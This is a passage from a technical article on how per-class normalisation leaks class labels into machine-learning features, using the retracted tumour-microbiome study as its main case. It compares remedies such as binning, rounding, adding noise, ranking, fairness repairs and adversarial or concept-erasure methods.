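*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024. Other papers had cited it 610 times by then, according to Retraction Watch. The retraction notice states that reviewers confirmed that "some of the findings of the article are affected" and that the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction. Zhu and colleagues attribute the retraction to both the human DNA and the normalisation, but the notice mentions neither, so the retraction does not prove there was a leak.

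In September 2025, a team led by Yuchen Ge and Salzberg published a larger reanalysis in *Science Translational Medicine*. They examined 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types, removed human reads using two reference genomes, and filtered out known contaminants. According to The Microbiologist, the 2020 study had typically counted 56 times as many microbial reads, and in 5% of cases 9,000 times as many. The team still found several known links, such as papillomavirus in cervical cancer and *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer. For many other cancers, Salzberg said, they found no association with a microbiome. These results strengthen the case against the original counts, but comparing read counts can't show what the normalisation did.

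The most direct follow-up on normalisation concerns fungi. In 2022, a group that included some of the original authors published a study of fungal DNA in TCGA, again using Voom-SNM. In *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, Coster, Margalit and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 2022 study had the same faults as the earlier work. They found that the inflated read counts had largely been fixed. Across 716 shared samples, the 2022 study's bacterial counts correlated at 0.54 with those of Gihawi and colleagues, compared with 0.02 for the 2020 counts.

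The normalised data still contained values that revealed the class. In prostate cancer, the third most important feature for separating tumours from normal tissue was the fungus *Parastagonospora*. Before normalisation, 665 of the 666 samples had no reads from it and the other had one. After normalisation, a single cutoff on its value picked out 351 samples, of which 332 were tumours.

Coster and colleagues report this as a precision of 94.6%, which makes the tag look stronger than it is. By their figures, about 600 of the 666 samples were tumours, so flagging samples at random would give a precision of 90%. The cutoff flags 55% of the tumours and 29% of the normal samples, which is better than guessing but far from perfect. Austin and Korem's objection also applies, because the column could contain information from other fungi. For their own analysis, Coster and colleagues replaced Voom-SNM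 with 14 combinations of methods that don't use the class, and accepted only results that held in all of them.

### What is settled, and which rerun would decide the rest

Several points hold whichever interpretation is right. The 2020 read counts were far too high for most microbes. The normalised table contains columns that predict the cancer type even though their raw counts were zero or nearly zero. Voom-SNM received the centre and hospital, which were related to the cancer type, and the sample type, which was the target of some models. It did not receive the cancer type itself. The normalised table is not sound evidence about particular microbes, and this affects more than a dozen later studies that Gihawi and colleagues say relied on the same data.

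It is still unclear how much of the published accuracy came from the normalisation. Austin and Korem recommend shuffling the labels before normalising and then rerunning everything. This test suits the models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue, because SNM would receive the shuffled sample types. It can miss a leak in the models that predict cancer type, because shuffling those labels breaks their link with the centres and hospitals. A pipeline that leaks through the centre would then score at chance and pass.

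A better rerun shuffles the counts and leaves everything else in place:

1. Keep each sample's cancer type, sample type, centre, hospital and other technical details together.
2. Reassign the rows of raw counts to the samples at random, moving each row as a whole.
3. Run Voom-SNM on the shuffled table and train the models with the original code.

The counts then contain no information about the cancer beyond chance, but the centres and hospitals still do. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5, normalisation has put that information into the table. If it comes close to the published figures, the leak alone could account for them. An AUROC near 0.5 would make tags in columns of zeros an unlikely explanation, but it would not rule out a leak that depends on real differences between centres, because shuffling removes those differences.

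A model trained only on the centre and hospital would also help. Its accuracy would show how much a model could gain from a perfect tag for both.

Neither run would show whether tumours have distinctive microbes. To test that, a team could take cleaned counts, without batch correction, from a centre that sequenced several cancers, then train the model on samples from some hospitals and test it on samples from others. Each cancer would need samples from at least two hospitals, and TCGA may not have enough for some types.

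## Removing the leak by binning

The tags in the cancer data were exact values, such as 3.078874655, that most samples of one cancer shared. *Binning* replaces each number with the index of the interval it falls in, which removes the exact value. It is useful when a team has a good reason to normalise by class, such as comparing patients within the same hospital, but doesn't want the model to recognise the hospital.

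1. Normalise each training row with the mean and standard deviation of its class.
2. For each column, put the normalised training values of all classes together and choose one set of edges for them.
3. Replace each value by the index of its interval. Leave the first and last intervals open-ended, so that every new value gets an index.
4. Delete the exact normalised values, the raw column and anything else calculated from either.
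5. Save the class statistics and the edges, and apply them unchanged to held-out and new rows.
6. Repeat the leak tests on the binned table.

Step 5 is easy to forget. In *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting*, Eyjolfsdottir and Branson (2026) store the bin edges with the trained model, so nobody can recompute them by accident.

Per-class normalisation maps the same raw value to a slightly different normalised value in each class. If no bin edge lies between these normalised values, they get the same index, and a model can't tell them apart. Binning also can't make the leak worse if all classes share the same edges, because the index then depends only on the normalised value. By the data-processing inequality, it can't contain more information about the class than that value did.

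In the gene example, one cut at zero is enough. The values −1 and −1.22 fall below it, and 0.82 and 1 fall above it. This restores the original column of 0s and 1s, so the leak drops from 1 bit to 0.007 bits and the accuracy of the best guess from 100% to 55%, the same as for the raw data. The team could have left the feature alone, because normalising and then binning a yes-or-no feature gains nothing.

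### How coarse the bins have to be

The 1-to-5 rating, whose ten normalised values each occur in only one class, is a harder case. Bins 0.1 wide change nothing, because the closest two values are 0.269 apart and each still gets a bin to itself. With bins 0.5 wide and edges at multiples of 0.5, some of the values merge:

| Bin | Share of class A | Share of class B |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 to −2 | none | 5% (rating 1) |
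| −2 to −1.5 | 10% (rating 1) | 10% (rating 2) |
| −1 to −0.5 | 20% (rating 2) | 20% (rating 3) |
| 0 to 0.5 | 40% (rating 3) | 40% (rating 4) |
| 0.5 to 1 | 20% (rating 4) | none |
| 1 to 1.5 | none | 25% (rating 5) |
| 1.5 to 2 | 10% (rating 5) | none |

Three of the bins now hold equal shares of both classes and reveal nothing. The other four each hold a single class. Three wide bins, cut at −0.5 and 0.5, mix the classes almost evenly:

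| Bin | Share of class A | Share of class B |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | 30% (ratings 1 and 2) | 35% (ratings 1, 2 and 3) |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 40% (rating 3) | 40% (rating 4) |
| Above 0.5 | 30% (ratings 4 and 5) | 25% (rating 5) |

With equally common classes, the results are:

| Version of the rating | Best-guess accuracy for the class | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 67.5% | 0.09 bits |
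| Normalised, exact | 100% | 1 bit |
| Bins 0.1 wide | 100% | 1 bit |
| Bins 0.5 wide | 65% | 0.30 bits |
| Three bins | 52.5% | 0.003 bits |

The bins 0.5 wide still carry more than three times as much information about the class as the raw rating, even though their lower accuracy, 65%, makes them look safe. They identify the class of 30% of the rows with certainty, whereas the raw rating only makes one class more likely than the other. A model that combines several such columns would identify the class of nearly every row with certainty.

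Binning removes the leak more easily from finely measured features. For example, if blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 in both classes, readings in whole millimetres lie 0.1 apart after normalisation. A bin 0.5 wide then holds five neighbouring readings from each class, so binning removes the decimals that revealed the class.

### Where to put the edges

The position of the bins matters as much as their width. If the edges of the 0.5-wide bins move by 0.25, to −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and so on, only one bin still contains both classes, and the accuracy of the best guess for the rating rises from 65% to 90%.

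Even with the edges fixed, a small change in the mean can raise the accuracy from 65% to 85%. A rating of 3 in class A normalises to exactly 0, which is an edge. If the mean of the training rows were 3.01 instead of 3, the rating would normalise to −0.009 and fall into the next bin down, which contains no class B values. Edges should therefore go in the gaps between common values, and it is worth shifting them slightly in both directions to check whether the leak comes back.

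Two standard methods place bin edges automatically. *Equal-width* bins divide the range into intervals of the same length. *Equal-frequency* bins, also called quantile bins, put roughly the same number of rows in each interval.

Equal-frequency bins are the usual default, but they work badly when values repeat. If software divides the normalised ratings into three equal-frequency bins, the two edges fall at 0 and 0.273, because these are the most common values. One value belongs to class A and the other to class B, so putting them in different bins helps reveal the class. The best guess of the class is then right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% when the bins are cut at −0.5 and 0.5.

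Equal-frequency binning does nothing to such a column when there are more bins than distinct values. *Binning as a Pretext Task* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure, which in this case gives each value its own bin. Eleven or more bins would therefore leave all ten class tags in place.

For the same reason, the binning inside a model is not a reliable way to remove the leak. Popular libraries for boosted trees sort each feature into bins before training to save time. *A Case for Library-Level k-Means Binning in Histogram Gradient-Boosted Trees* (Labovich, 2025) gives 255 bins as the common default, which is more than enough to keep ten values apart.

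Equal-width bins handle outliers poorly. If most normalised values lie between −3 and 3 but one is 40, ten equal-width bins are each 4.3 wide, and nearly every row falls into the first two. This may remove the leak, but it also removes most of the feature's information. Equal-frequency bins separate the bulk of the data better but group outliers with ordinary values. In Labovich's example, a thousand extreme values among a million rows share a bin with about 3,000 ordinary ones. For hiding a class, equal-width bins with the extremes gathered into open-ended outer bins are a reasonable starting point.

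Labovich proposes a third method, *k-means* binning, which groups nearby values to minimise the spread within each bin. It tends to put bin edges in gaps between values. On the normalised ratings, the best grouping into five bins puts neighbouring values from the two classes together and lowers the accuracy to 55%. However, Labovich developed the method to improve predictions and did not test it on leaks.

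All three methods choose bin edges without using the class. Methods that choose edges to predict the class as well as possible are unsuitable here because they place edges where the class changes, which in a leaky column is in the gaps between the tags.

### Choosing the number of bins

Rules of thumb for histograms don't help much. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016), which removes a feature's influence to audit a model, sets its bins by the Freedman–Diaconis rule. Each bin is 2 × IQR / ∛*n* wide, where *n* is the number of rows and IQR is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted data. For the normalised rating, this gives a width of 0.31 with 1,000 rows and 0.031 with a million. The bins get narrower as the data grow, but the class tags don't move, so a large dataset would still leak the class.

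The audit method also assumes that the last digits of a measurement are often just error and that only the leading digits need removing. But in a class-normalised column, the last digits may be the ones that leak the class.

A better way is to measure both effects of binning and plot them against bin width:

1. Pick a range of widths, say 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations.
2. At each width, train a random forest to predict the class from all the binned columns, using cross-validation on the training rows.
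3. At each width, train the intended model to predict the target.
4. Choose the narrowest bins at which class accuracy has fallen to an acceptable level and stays there when the edges move.

The acceptable accuracy depends on the purpose. If the model must not recognise the class, a forest's accuracy at predicting the class should fall to chance. If the concern is only what normalisation added, accuracy should fall to what a forest reaches on the same columns with pooled normalisation. For a single column, it also helps to plot mutual information, since the 65% looked safer than it was.

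The class curve doesn't always fall as the bins get wider. With bin edges at multiples of the width, the best guess for the rating is right 60% of the time with bins 0.6 wide but 65% of the time with bins 0.8 wide, because the wider bins happen to separate a pair that the narrower ones merged.

If binning lowers target accuracy as well as class accuracy, the model may have been using the class tag, or the bins may have destroyed real detail. Binning a copy of the table with pooled normalisation helps to tell these apart. That copy loses similar detail but has no class tag, so if target accuracy falls only in the class-normalised version, the model was probably using the tag.

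Choosing a bin width this way means trying several and keeping one that looks good, so the final leak test must be run on rows that were not used to choose the width.

### What binning costs in predictive performance

Binning loses information. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026), which studies models that add up one curve per feature, notes that all points in a bin become indistinguishable along that feature. If the true relationship is smooth, the resulting error shrinks roughly in proportion to the bin width.

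Binning usually reduces performance very little when there are many bins. Labovich compared boosted trees on 33 datasets, using either exact feature values or features split into 255 bins. With equal-frequency bins, AUROC was the same or higher on 13 of the 15 classification datasets, and the largest drop was 0.013. Equal-width bins did worse on a few datasets, including one about electricity prices, where the AUROC was 0.918 against 0.960.

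Binning can do far more harm when the target is numeric. On a set of Brazilian house rents with very skewed features, equal-frequency bins multiplied the squared error by 2.5 and equal-width bins by 9.4, while k-means bins raised it by only 13%. With 63 bins, the equal-width error was 16 times that of exact values. Labovich attributes this to the fact that a classifier gives a merged bin one probability, which can be wrong by only a limited amount, while the squared error of one number predicted for a mixed bin has no upper limit.

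But 255 bins would rarely hide a class, so studies with few bins are more relevant. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) trained shallow decision trees on five datasets with different numbers of equal-frequency bins. Average test accuracy was 78.8% with 5 bins, 79.1% with 10, and 79.3% with 20, 50 or 100. They used a single split of each dataset, and their trees had at most four levels. Such a tree can use only a few thresholds, so a larger model might lose more from coarse bins.

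Three bins can be enough for some medical data. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, built a network that sorts each measurement into three ranges, roughly low, normal and high. They scored it by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity:

| Dataset | Network with three bins | Best model on exact values |
|---|---|---|
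| Cirrhosis | 0.689 | 0.684 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 0.737 | 0.745 |

The datasets are small, with 158 to 768 patients, so the differences mean little. The network also learned its ranges from the target. A team trying to hide a class shouldn't do the same if the class is related to the target. Three ranges chosen without the target would probably do somewhat worse.

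Some researchers report that binning helps neural networks. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024) suggest that it lets a network learn something separate about each range of a feature, which is hard to do from a single continuous number. Their model for predicting survival times, *DNAMite*, performed about as well as others, but that doesn't show what the binning contributed. *On Learning Representations for Tabular Data Distillation* (2025), a paper on compressing tables into small training sets, found that binned inputs consistently lost less performance than scaled ones, though on only five datasets.

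Lee and colleagues give their networks exact values, which would keep the leak, and train them to predict the bin indices during pretraining. Their reported gains on 25 datasets are therefore not evidence for binning the inputs, though they are sometimes cited as such.

*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) looks for changes that would reverse a model's unfavourable decisions. On a dataset about employees leaving their jobs, it still beat competing methods with five bins per feature. It suggests five as a practical minimum because coarser bins can merge values that mean different things. The rating needed three bins, which is below that minimum. If no number of bins both removes the leak and keeps values with different meanings apart, binning is the wrong remedy for that column.

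None of these studies binned a class-normalised column, so their figures measure the accuracy lost by using coarser features, not how much a team would lose in its own project. The plot of target accuracy is a better guide to that loss.

### How the leak survives

**The exact column stays in the table.** If the unbinned normalised rating remains, the class is still readable in every row. Keeping the *raw* rating alongside the binned one also leaks the class. A model can predict the class with 67.5% accuracy from the raw rating alone, 52.5% from the three-bin version alone, and 87.5% from both together. A rating of 3 is in the middle bin for class A and the lowest bin for class B, and a rating of 4 is in the top bin for A and the middle bin for B, so the two columns together reveal the class of every row with either rating.

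**Bin edges computed separately for each class can leak the class.** Like the means, they are class-dependent statistics. For a continuous feature, separate equal-frequency edges may do no harm, because each bin holds the same share of every class. Repeated values can make these shares unequal. Suppose software computes three equal-frequency bins for each class's ratings, merges edges that coincide, and puts a value that equals an edge in the upper bin. In class A both edges fall on the rating 3, which leaves two bins, while class B gets three. The third bin index then occurs only in class B, and the best guess of the class from the index is right 82.5% of the time. Replacing values by the average of their bin is even worse, because the averages differ between classes and so reveal the class.

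**Binning can fail to remove the leak when a common value lies near a bin edge.** Take a gene variant found in 19% of class A and 21% of class B. After normalisation, a 0 becomes −0.484 in A and −0.516 in B. The three bins that worked for the rating have an edge at −0.5, which separates these two values. Since about 80% of the rows are zeros, the best guess of the class from the binned value is right 90.5% of the time, compared with 51% from the raw variant. Using two bins split at zero instead would bring this back to 51%.

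In a wide table, binning is likely to leave the leak in at least one column. If a value's two versions are 0.01 apart and the bins are 0.5 wide, a randomly placed bin edge separates them 2% of the time. In a table with 1,000 such columns, about 20 will still leak the class, and a decision tree can predict the class from just one of them.

**Small differences add up.** In the three-bin rating, class B has slightly more low values and slightly fewer high ones. Suppose a table has many columns like this, independent of one another within each class. Subtracting the number of high values in a row from the number of low values identifies the class about 74% of the time with 100 columns and 98% with 1,000. These figures would be lower for real columns that carry overlapping information.

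**The classes have differently shaped distributions.** Binning merges values separated by a small offset, but some leaks come from a difference in shape instead. In the blood protein example, a few extreme values squeezed most sick patients into a band between −0.51 and −0.16. With three bins cut at −0.5 and 0.5, the middle bin holds 88% of the sick patients but only 29% of the healthy ones, and guessing the class from the bin is right about 80% of the time. With a single cut at zero, guessing is still right 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the raw levels. Wider bins can't fix this, though ranking values within each class might.

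Missing values are commonly given their own bin, and the distillation study recommends this because the absence of a value can itself be informative. But a feature that is constant in one class may come out of the normalisation as missing for that whole class, and the extra bin then holds exactly those rows.

### Soft binning keeps the exact value

Some methods called binning don't discard anything. In *soft* binning, a value belongs partly to one bin and partly to its neighbour. Eyjolfsdottir and Branson use it to represent the movements of flies. If a value *x* lies in a bin with centre *c* and width *w*, they compute

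*d* = |*x* − *c*| / *w*

and give weight 1 − *d* to that bin and *d* to the next bin on the side where *x* lies.

In class B, a rating of 4 has the normalised value 0.273. With bins 0.5 wide, it lies in the bin centred on 0.25, so *d* is 0.046 and the weights are 0.954 and 0.046. In class A, a rating of 3 has the normalised value 0, which lies at the edge of the same bin, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary binning makes these two rows identical, but here their weights differ, and anyone can recover the first row's normalised value as 0.25 + 0.046 × 0.5 = 0.273. The class accuracy for the rating stays at 100%.

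The network by Karolczak and Stefanowski begins its training with another version, in which each value belongs to every bin with a weight that falls off along a bell curve. For two bins with centres *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, weights *b*₁ and *b*₂, and a curve of width *σ*, the value is again easy to recover:

*x* = (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)/2 + *σ*² ln(*b*₁/*b*₂) / (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)

They later switch to ordinary bins, but by then the network has learned where to put the bins, possibly using a class tag.

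Binning schemes that keep the exact value are usually designed to do so. One variant of *ConTextTab* (2025), a model for tables, uses soft bins to preserve fine detail. *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) combines the index of an equal-frequency bin with the value's position inside it, which also preserves fine detail. These designs are sensible for prediction but useless for removing a leak. When a pipeline's documentation mentions binning, a quick check is to count the distinct outputs per column, since ordinary binning can't produce more of them than there are bins.

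### Rounding instead of binning

Rounding is equal-width binning with fixed edges. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, gives bins of width 1 with edges at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and so on. Rounding needs no fitting or stored edges, and it keeps values on the original scale, which suits models that multiply a feature by a weight.

The drawback of rounding is that it doesn't let you choose the bin edges, and decimal places offer only a few bin widths. Class accuracy for the rating drops straight from 100% at one decimal place to 55% at whole numbers, as in the earlier rounding test. Rounding to the nearest half gives 90%, because it puts the edges at the unlucky positions described earlier. Rounding to whole numbers also fails to remove the leak for the variant found in 19% of one class and 21% of the other, because −0.484 becomes 0 and −0.516 becomes −1.

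Rounding is therefore a good first attempt on a table of finely measured features. For columns with few distinct values, someone needs to choose the bin edges by looking at where the values lie.

### New rows still need a class

Binning hides the class from the model, but the pipeline still needs the class to bin a new row. For example, a new patient's rating of 3 falls in the middle bin with class A's statistics and in the lowest bin with class B's. This is no problem if the class is the hospital, which is known for a new patient, but if it is the diagnosis that the model should predict, nobody knows yet which bin is correct.

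Normalising new rows with pooled statistics doesn't fix such a model. With a pooled mean of 3.35 and standard deviation of 1.15, ratings of 1 and 2 fall in the lowest bin, 3 in the middle bin, and 4 and 5 in the top bin, whatever the class. But during training, the lowest bin held slightly more of class B and the top bin slightly more of class A. A model that learned this would predict B for low ratings and A for high ratings, although high ratings are actually more common in B. It would be right at most 42.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the class is the target, the team has to drop the per-class normalisation itself.

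Binning reduces a leak but may not remove it, even when the grouping is known. The amount of class information that remains can change with the data, the classes or the bin edges, so the leak tests need to be rerun after any such change.

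## Choosing another remedy

The best replacement for per-class normalisation depends on whether anyone will know a new row's class and whether the model is allowed to use it.

### When the class is the target

Pooled normalisation, using statistics from the training rows alone, is the safe choice. It converts a rating of 1 to −2.04 in both classes, and the best guess of the class from the rating is right 67.5% of the time, the same as with the raw data. The 100% accuracy from per-class normalisation could not be achieved on new rows.

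The team should save the pooled mean and standard deviation and apply them unchanged to new rows. If a clinic recalculated the mean for each week's patients, a week with many sick people would shift everyone's values. Decision-tree models use only the order of the values, so the team can skip normalisation for them. A team that must also correct for differences between sites while preserving information about the target needs a method like PrettYharmonize, which tries possible targets for each new row.

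### When the model may use the class

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia at two known hospitals and is meant to take local disease rates into account. The team can normalise the features with pooled statistics and add the hospital as a column. This loses no information, because the ordinary value and the hospital determine the hospital-normalised value. In ordinary linear regression, adding the hospital column gives every other feature the same weight as subtracting the hospital means would.

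An open column lets the team measure its influence. They can change only the hospital in each held-out row and see how far the predictions move. This wouldn't work properly with hospital-normalised features, which would still contain information about the old hospital. The team can also compare the AUROC over all patients with the AUROC within each hospital. As in the earlier pneumonia example, knowing the hospital alone improves only the AUROC over all patients.

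Leaving out the class column does not hide the class from a model. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, trained models to predict whether people released from custody in a Florida county would be arrested again. Race was not an input, but the predictions still differed sharply by race because features such as the number of earlier offences were related to it. Anyone who needs to eliminate a group difference has to remove it from the remaining features.

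### Normalising to a reference group

One way to do this is to measure the difference on people who should be alike everywhere, such as healthy controls. The team computes a mean and standard deviation from each hospital's controls and uses them to normalise everyone at that hospital. Normalising a new patient's data then requires knowing their hospital but not their diagnosis. In the earlier example of two hospitals with very different shares of patients, subtracting each hospital's overall mean shrank a real difference of 10 units to 3.6, while subtracting the controls' mean keeps it at 10.

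In *Multimodal analysis of cell-free DNA whole-genome sequencing for pediatric cancers*, Peneder, Stütz and colleagues (2021) used this method to detect Ewing sarcoma, a childhood cancer, from fragments of DNA in the blood. They had 103 samples from patients but only 22 healthy controls, so they added 46 controls from two published datasets. They then scaled each dataset by the mean and standard deviation of its own controls.

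The published datasets contained only healthy people, so any remaining trace of the dataset would have helped a model identify the class. To guard against this, the researchers trained separate models to distinguish the patients from each of the three control sets, and averaged the results. The AUROC reached 0.97. Separate training doesn't remove the risk for the published sets, because a model can still tell controls from patients by recognising the dataset. The similar results with the team's own 22 controls are more reassuring, because those controls belonged to the same study as the patients.

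Peneder and colleagues also used classifiers to try to tell their own controls from the published ones. The classifiers scored well below an AUROC of 0.5. They attribute this to the reversal described earlier for logistic regression, because they had scaled the complete datasets before holding rows out. They took the result as a sign that the normalisation had worked, but the reversal could also have masked a small leak. The test would have been cleaner if they had computed the normalisation statistics from the training controls alone.

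That test would also miss a second leak. After normalisation, people whose data were used to calculate the mean and standard deviation end up slightly closer to zero than other people. With 22 controls and a bell-shaped feature, the average squared value is 0.95 for the controls themselves and about 1.16 for other healthy people. Over 380 unrelated features, this difference would separate the two groups about 90% of the time. Peneder and colleagues used sets of 380 or more features, but measurements along a genome are far from unrelated. The effect can hardly explain their AUROC of 0.93 from seven features.

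Percentiles can leak the class more directly. *Correcting for batch effects in case-control microbiome studies* (Gibbons, Duvallet and Alm, 2018) replaced each bacterial measurement by its percentile among the healthy controls of the same study, so that studies could be combined. Before normalisation, healthy people in two studies differed significantly in 681 of 1,021 groups of bacteria. Afterwards, the researchers could detect no overall difference between studies.

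But their software ranks the controls against themselves and counts a tied value as half below, so each control counts itself as half. Four controls therefore get percentiles of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5, while a patient who ties with no control can only get 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. This half-step offset hardly matters for the statistical tests that Gibbons and colleagues had in mind, but a decision tree could use it to tell controls from patients.

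The fix for both leaks is to reserve some controls for computing the statistics and keep them out of training and testing. Every batch needs plenty of controls, and "healthy" has to mean the same thing in all of them. Because the reference statistics differ between hospitals, repeated values can still reveal the hospital, just as the normalised ratings revealed the class.

### Normalising each sample by its own values

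Some differences between batches, such as how much DNA a laboratory sequenced, affect a whole sample alike. Dividing each count by the sample's total removes them without using any other sample. A bacterium with 50 reads out of 10,000 and one with 500 out of 100,000 both become 0.005, and a zero stays zero. By the data-processing inequality, this division cannot add information about the sample's class.

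This simple method also works well for prediction. *Proportion-based normalizations outperform compositional data transformations in machine learning applications* (Yerke, Fry Brumit and Fodor, 2024) compared transformations on 65 prediction tasks from four datasets, using random forests. Proportions and close variants beat most alternatives by a small but consistent margin. Even raw counts did better than log-ratio methods such as the centred log-ratio.

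Per-sample normalisation can't correct a batch difference that affects only one feature, for example when a laboratory's kit misses a particular bacterium. It doesn't fully hide a sample's total read count either, because the smallest possible non-zero proportion is one read divided by that total. It also requires features in the same unit, so it makes no sense for a table of ages, weights and blood pressures.

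### Adding noise

If a team wants to keep the class-normalised values, it can blur them with random noise instead of binning them. The noise has to be wider than the gaps between the values of different classes. For the rating, the smallest gap is 0.27:

| Random number added to each value | Best-guess accuracy for the class |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Between −0.1 and 0.1 | 100% |
| Between −0.25 and 0.25 | 80% |
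| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 60% |

Adding noise avoids the risk of a badly placed bin edge, but in a wide table the small remaining differences add up across columns, as they do with binning. The team should also store only one noisy copy of the data, because averaging several copies would recover the exact values.

### Ranking within each class

Another remedy replaces each value with its rank within its own class, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a continuous feature, the ranks spread evenly over that scale in every class, whatever the original distributions. This deals with a leak that binning could not remove. In the blood protein example, the best guess reached 95% accuracy after per-class standardisation, and ranking lowers that to 55%. The remaining 5 points above 50% come from the tenth of the sick patients who all have a level of 10 and so share one rank.

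Ties like this can bring back the whole leak. Take the gene variant, which 50% of class A and 60% of class B have. The usual rule gives tied rows the middle of the range they occupy:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of ranks for a 0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.40 |
| Middle rank of a 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Range of ranks for a 1 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.40 to 1 |
| Middle rank of a 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The four middle ranks are all different, so a lookup table again identifies every row's class. Breaking ties at random solves this by giving each row a random number from its range, which spreads both classes evenly between 0 and 1. However, a value between 0.40 and 0.50 could then be a 0 from class A or a 1 from class B, so for 10% of the rows it is no longer possible to tell whether the patient has the variant.

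Different class sizes can cause a leak even without ties. The middle ranks are 0.005, 0.015 and so on in a class of 100 rows, but 0.0033, 0.01 and so on in a class of 150, so the two classes have no values in common. Drawing a random number from each row's own small range fixes this too.

Random draws hide the class in individual features but can leave it detectable from the relationships between them. In the earlier example, where two features have opposite correlations at two hospitals, checking whether a patient's two ranks are on the same side of 0.5 still identifies the hospital about 80% of the time.

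### Repairing features to hide a protected attribute

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, used ranks to hide attributes such as sex from models that make decisions about people. Their repair works on one numerical feature at a time:

1. Find the value's rank within its own group.
2. Look up the value that has this rank in each group.
3. Replace the original value with the median of those values.

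With two groups, the median is the midpoint. In the paper's invented example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get 625, the midpoint of their scores. For normal distributions like these, the repair differs from per-class standardisation only in the scale of the result.

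Their software also avoids the problem with class sizes by sorting each group into the same number of buckets, set by the size of the smallest group. A team can choose a partial repair, which moves each value only part of the way and so keeps more of the signal, but also more of the group difference. A halfway repair would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

Feldman and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model lost after the repair, using the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes. Hiding sex in a dataset about income lowered this average from about 74% to 72%. Hiding whether applicants were under 25 in a German credit dataset lowered it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. They checked the repaired data with two linear classifiers and a simple model based on bell curves, none of which is good at finding repeated values.

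Johndrow and Lum point out that the repair does nothing for a yes-or-no feature, because all the ones still share one value and all the zeros another. They break ties at random instead, and they deal with correlations by repairing the features in a chain. They adjust the first feature for the group, the next for the group and the adjusted first feature, and so on:

*u*<sub>j</sub> = *F*(*x*<sub>j</sub> | group, adjusted features 1 to *j* − 1)

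Here *F* gives the share of comparable rows with a value no higher than *x*<sub>j</sub>, and *u*<sub>j</sub> is the new rank. If every *F* is correct, the adjusted features together contain no information about the group. In the example with opposite correlations, the second feature's new rank shows only how high its value is among patients at that hospital with the same first value, so the check on the two ranks drops to 50%.

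In practice, a statistical model has to estimate each *F*, and its errors leave some information about the group in the features. Johndrow and Lum simulated 10,000 rows with two features whose relationship differed between the groups. After they adjusted each feature separately, one group still had many more very high predictions. Chaining made the two groups' predictions nearly identical. These predictions came from a linear regression, so they don't show whether a decision tree could still have identified a row's group.

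Ranking and both repairs need the group of every new row. The 2023 paper *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* offers a repair that doesn't need it, but that repair handles only one attribute with two categories.

### Training a model to hide the class

In *adversarial removal*, a neural network called the encoder learns to transform each row into a new set of numbers. A predictor learns to predict the target from these numbers, while an adversary learns to predict the class from them. Training adjusts the encoder so that the predictor does well and the adversary does badly. Only training uses the class, so new rows don't need a class label. Because the encoder's only input is the row's features, it can't add a class tag to raw or pooled data.

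But even if the adversary can't predict the class, another classifier may be able to. Suppose a team trains an encoder on class-normalised ratings against a linear adversary. The adversary scores at chance from the start, as any linear classifier would, so the encoder gets no training signal to remove class information. A decision tree could then still identify every row's class.

Stronger adversaries can also miss a leak. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) says that removing information so that nonlinear classifiers can't recover it is still largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested methods for removing gender or race from language models' internal representations of texts. After each removal, they trained several kinds of nonlinear classifier to recover the attribute and reported the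 highest accuracy. Even with the best earlier method in each test, that accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

Their own method, Obliviator, replaces the adversary with a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. It brought recovery of the attribute close to chance, but often made the target harder to predict. Accuracy on the target fell further when they made race and target more strongly related in the training data.

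*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that loses less of the other information. It uses a similar measure, but also trains a decoder to rebuild the original representation from the cleaned one plus the attribute, which encourages the encoder to keep everything else. On short biographies, with gender recovery at about 56%, roughly chance, a classifier could still predict the person's profession 74% of the time, compared with about 61% for the better version of Obliviator. Simai and colleagues prove that removal is complete if the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the cleaned representation is exactly independent of the attribute, but training guarantees neither. They warn that too little removal can give "a false sense of protection".

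These experiments used representations of text, and class tags in a table may be harder to remove. Akbari and colleagues assume that the dependence they measure is smooth, but a tag that separates 0.998 from 1.000 is not. Starting from pooled features is therefore safer than relying on the encoder to clean class-normalised ones. Afterwards, the team should train new classifiers, including a decision tree and a random forest, on the encoder's output and judge the removal by the one that recovers the class best.

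### Comparing the remedies

When the class is the target, any remedy that needs a new row's class is ruled out.

| Remedy | Information needed for a new row | Leak that can remain | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled statistics | Saved mean and standard deviation | None added, but real class differences stay | None |
| Class as an open column | Class | The whole class, but visibly | None |
| Reference group | Batch, with enough controls in it | The batch, through repeated values | Little, if the batch affects sick and healthy people alike |
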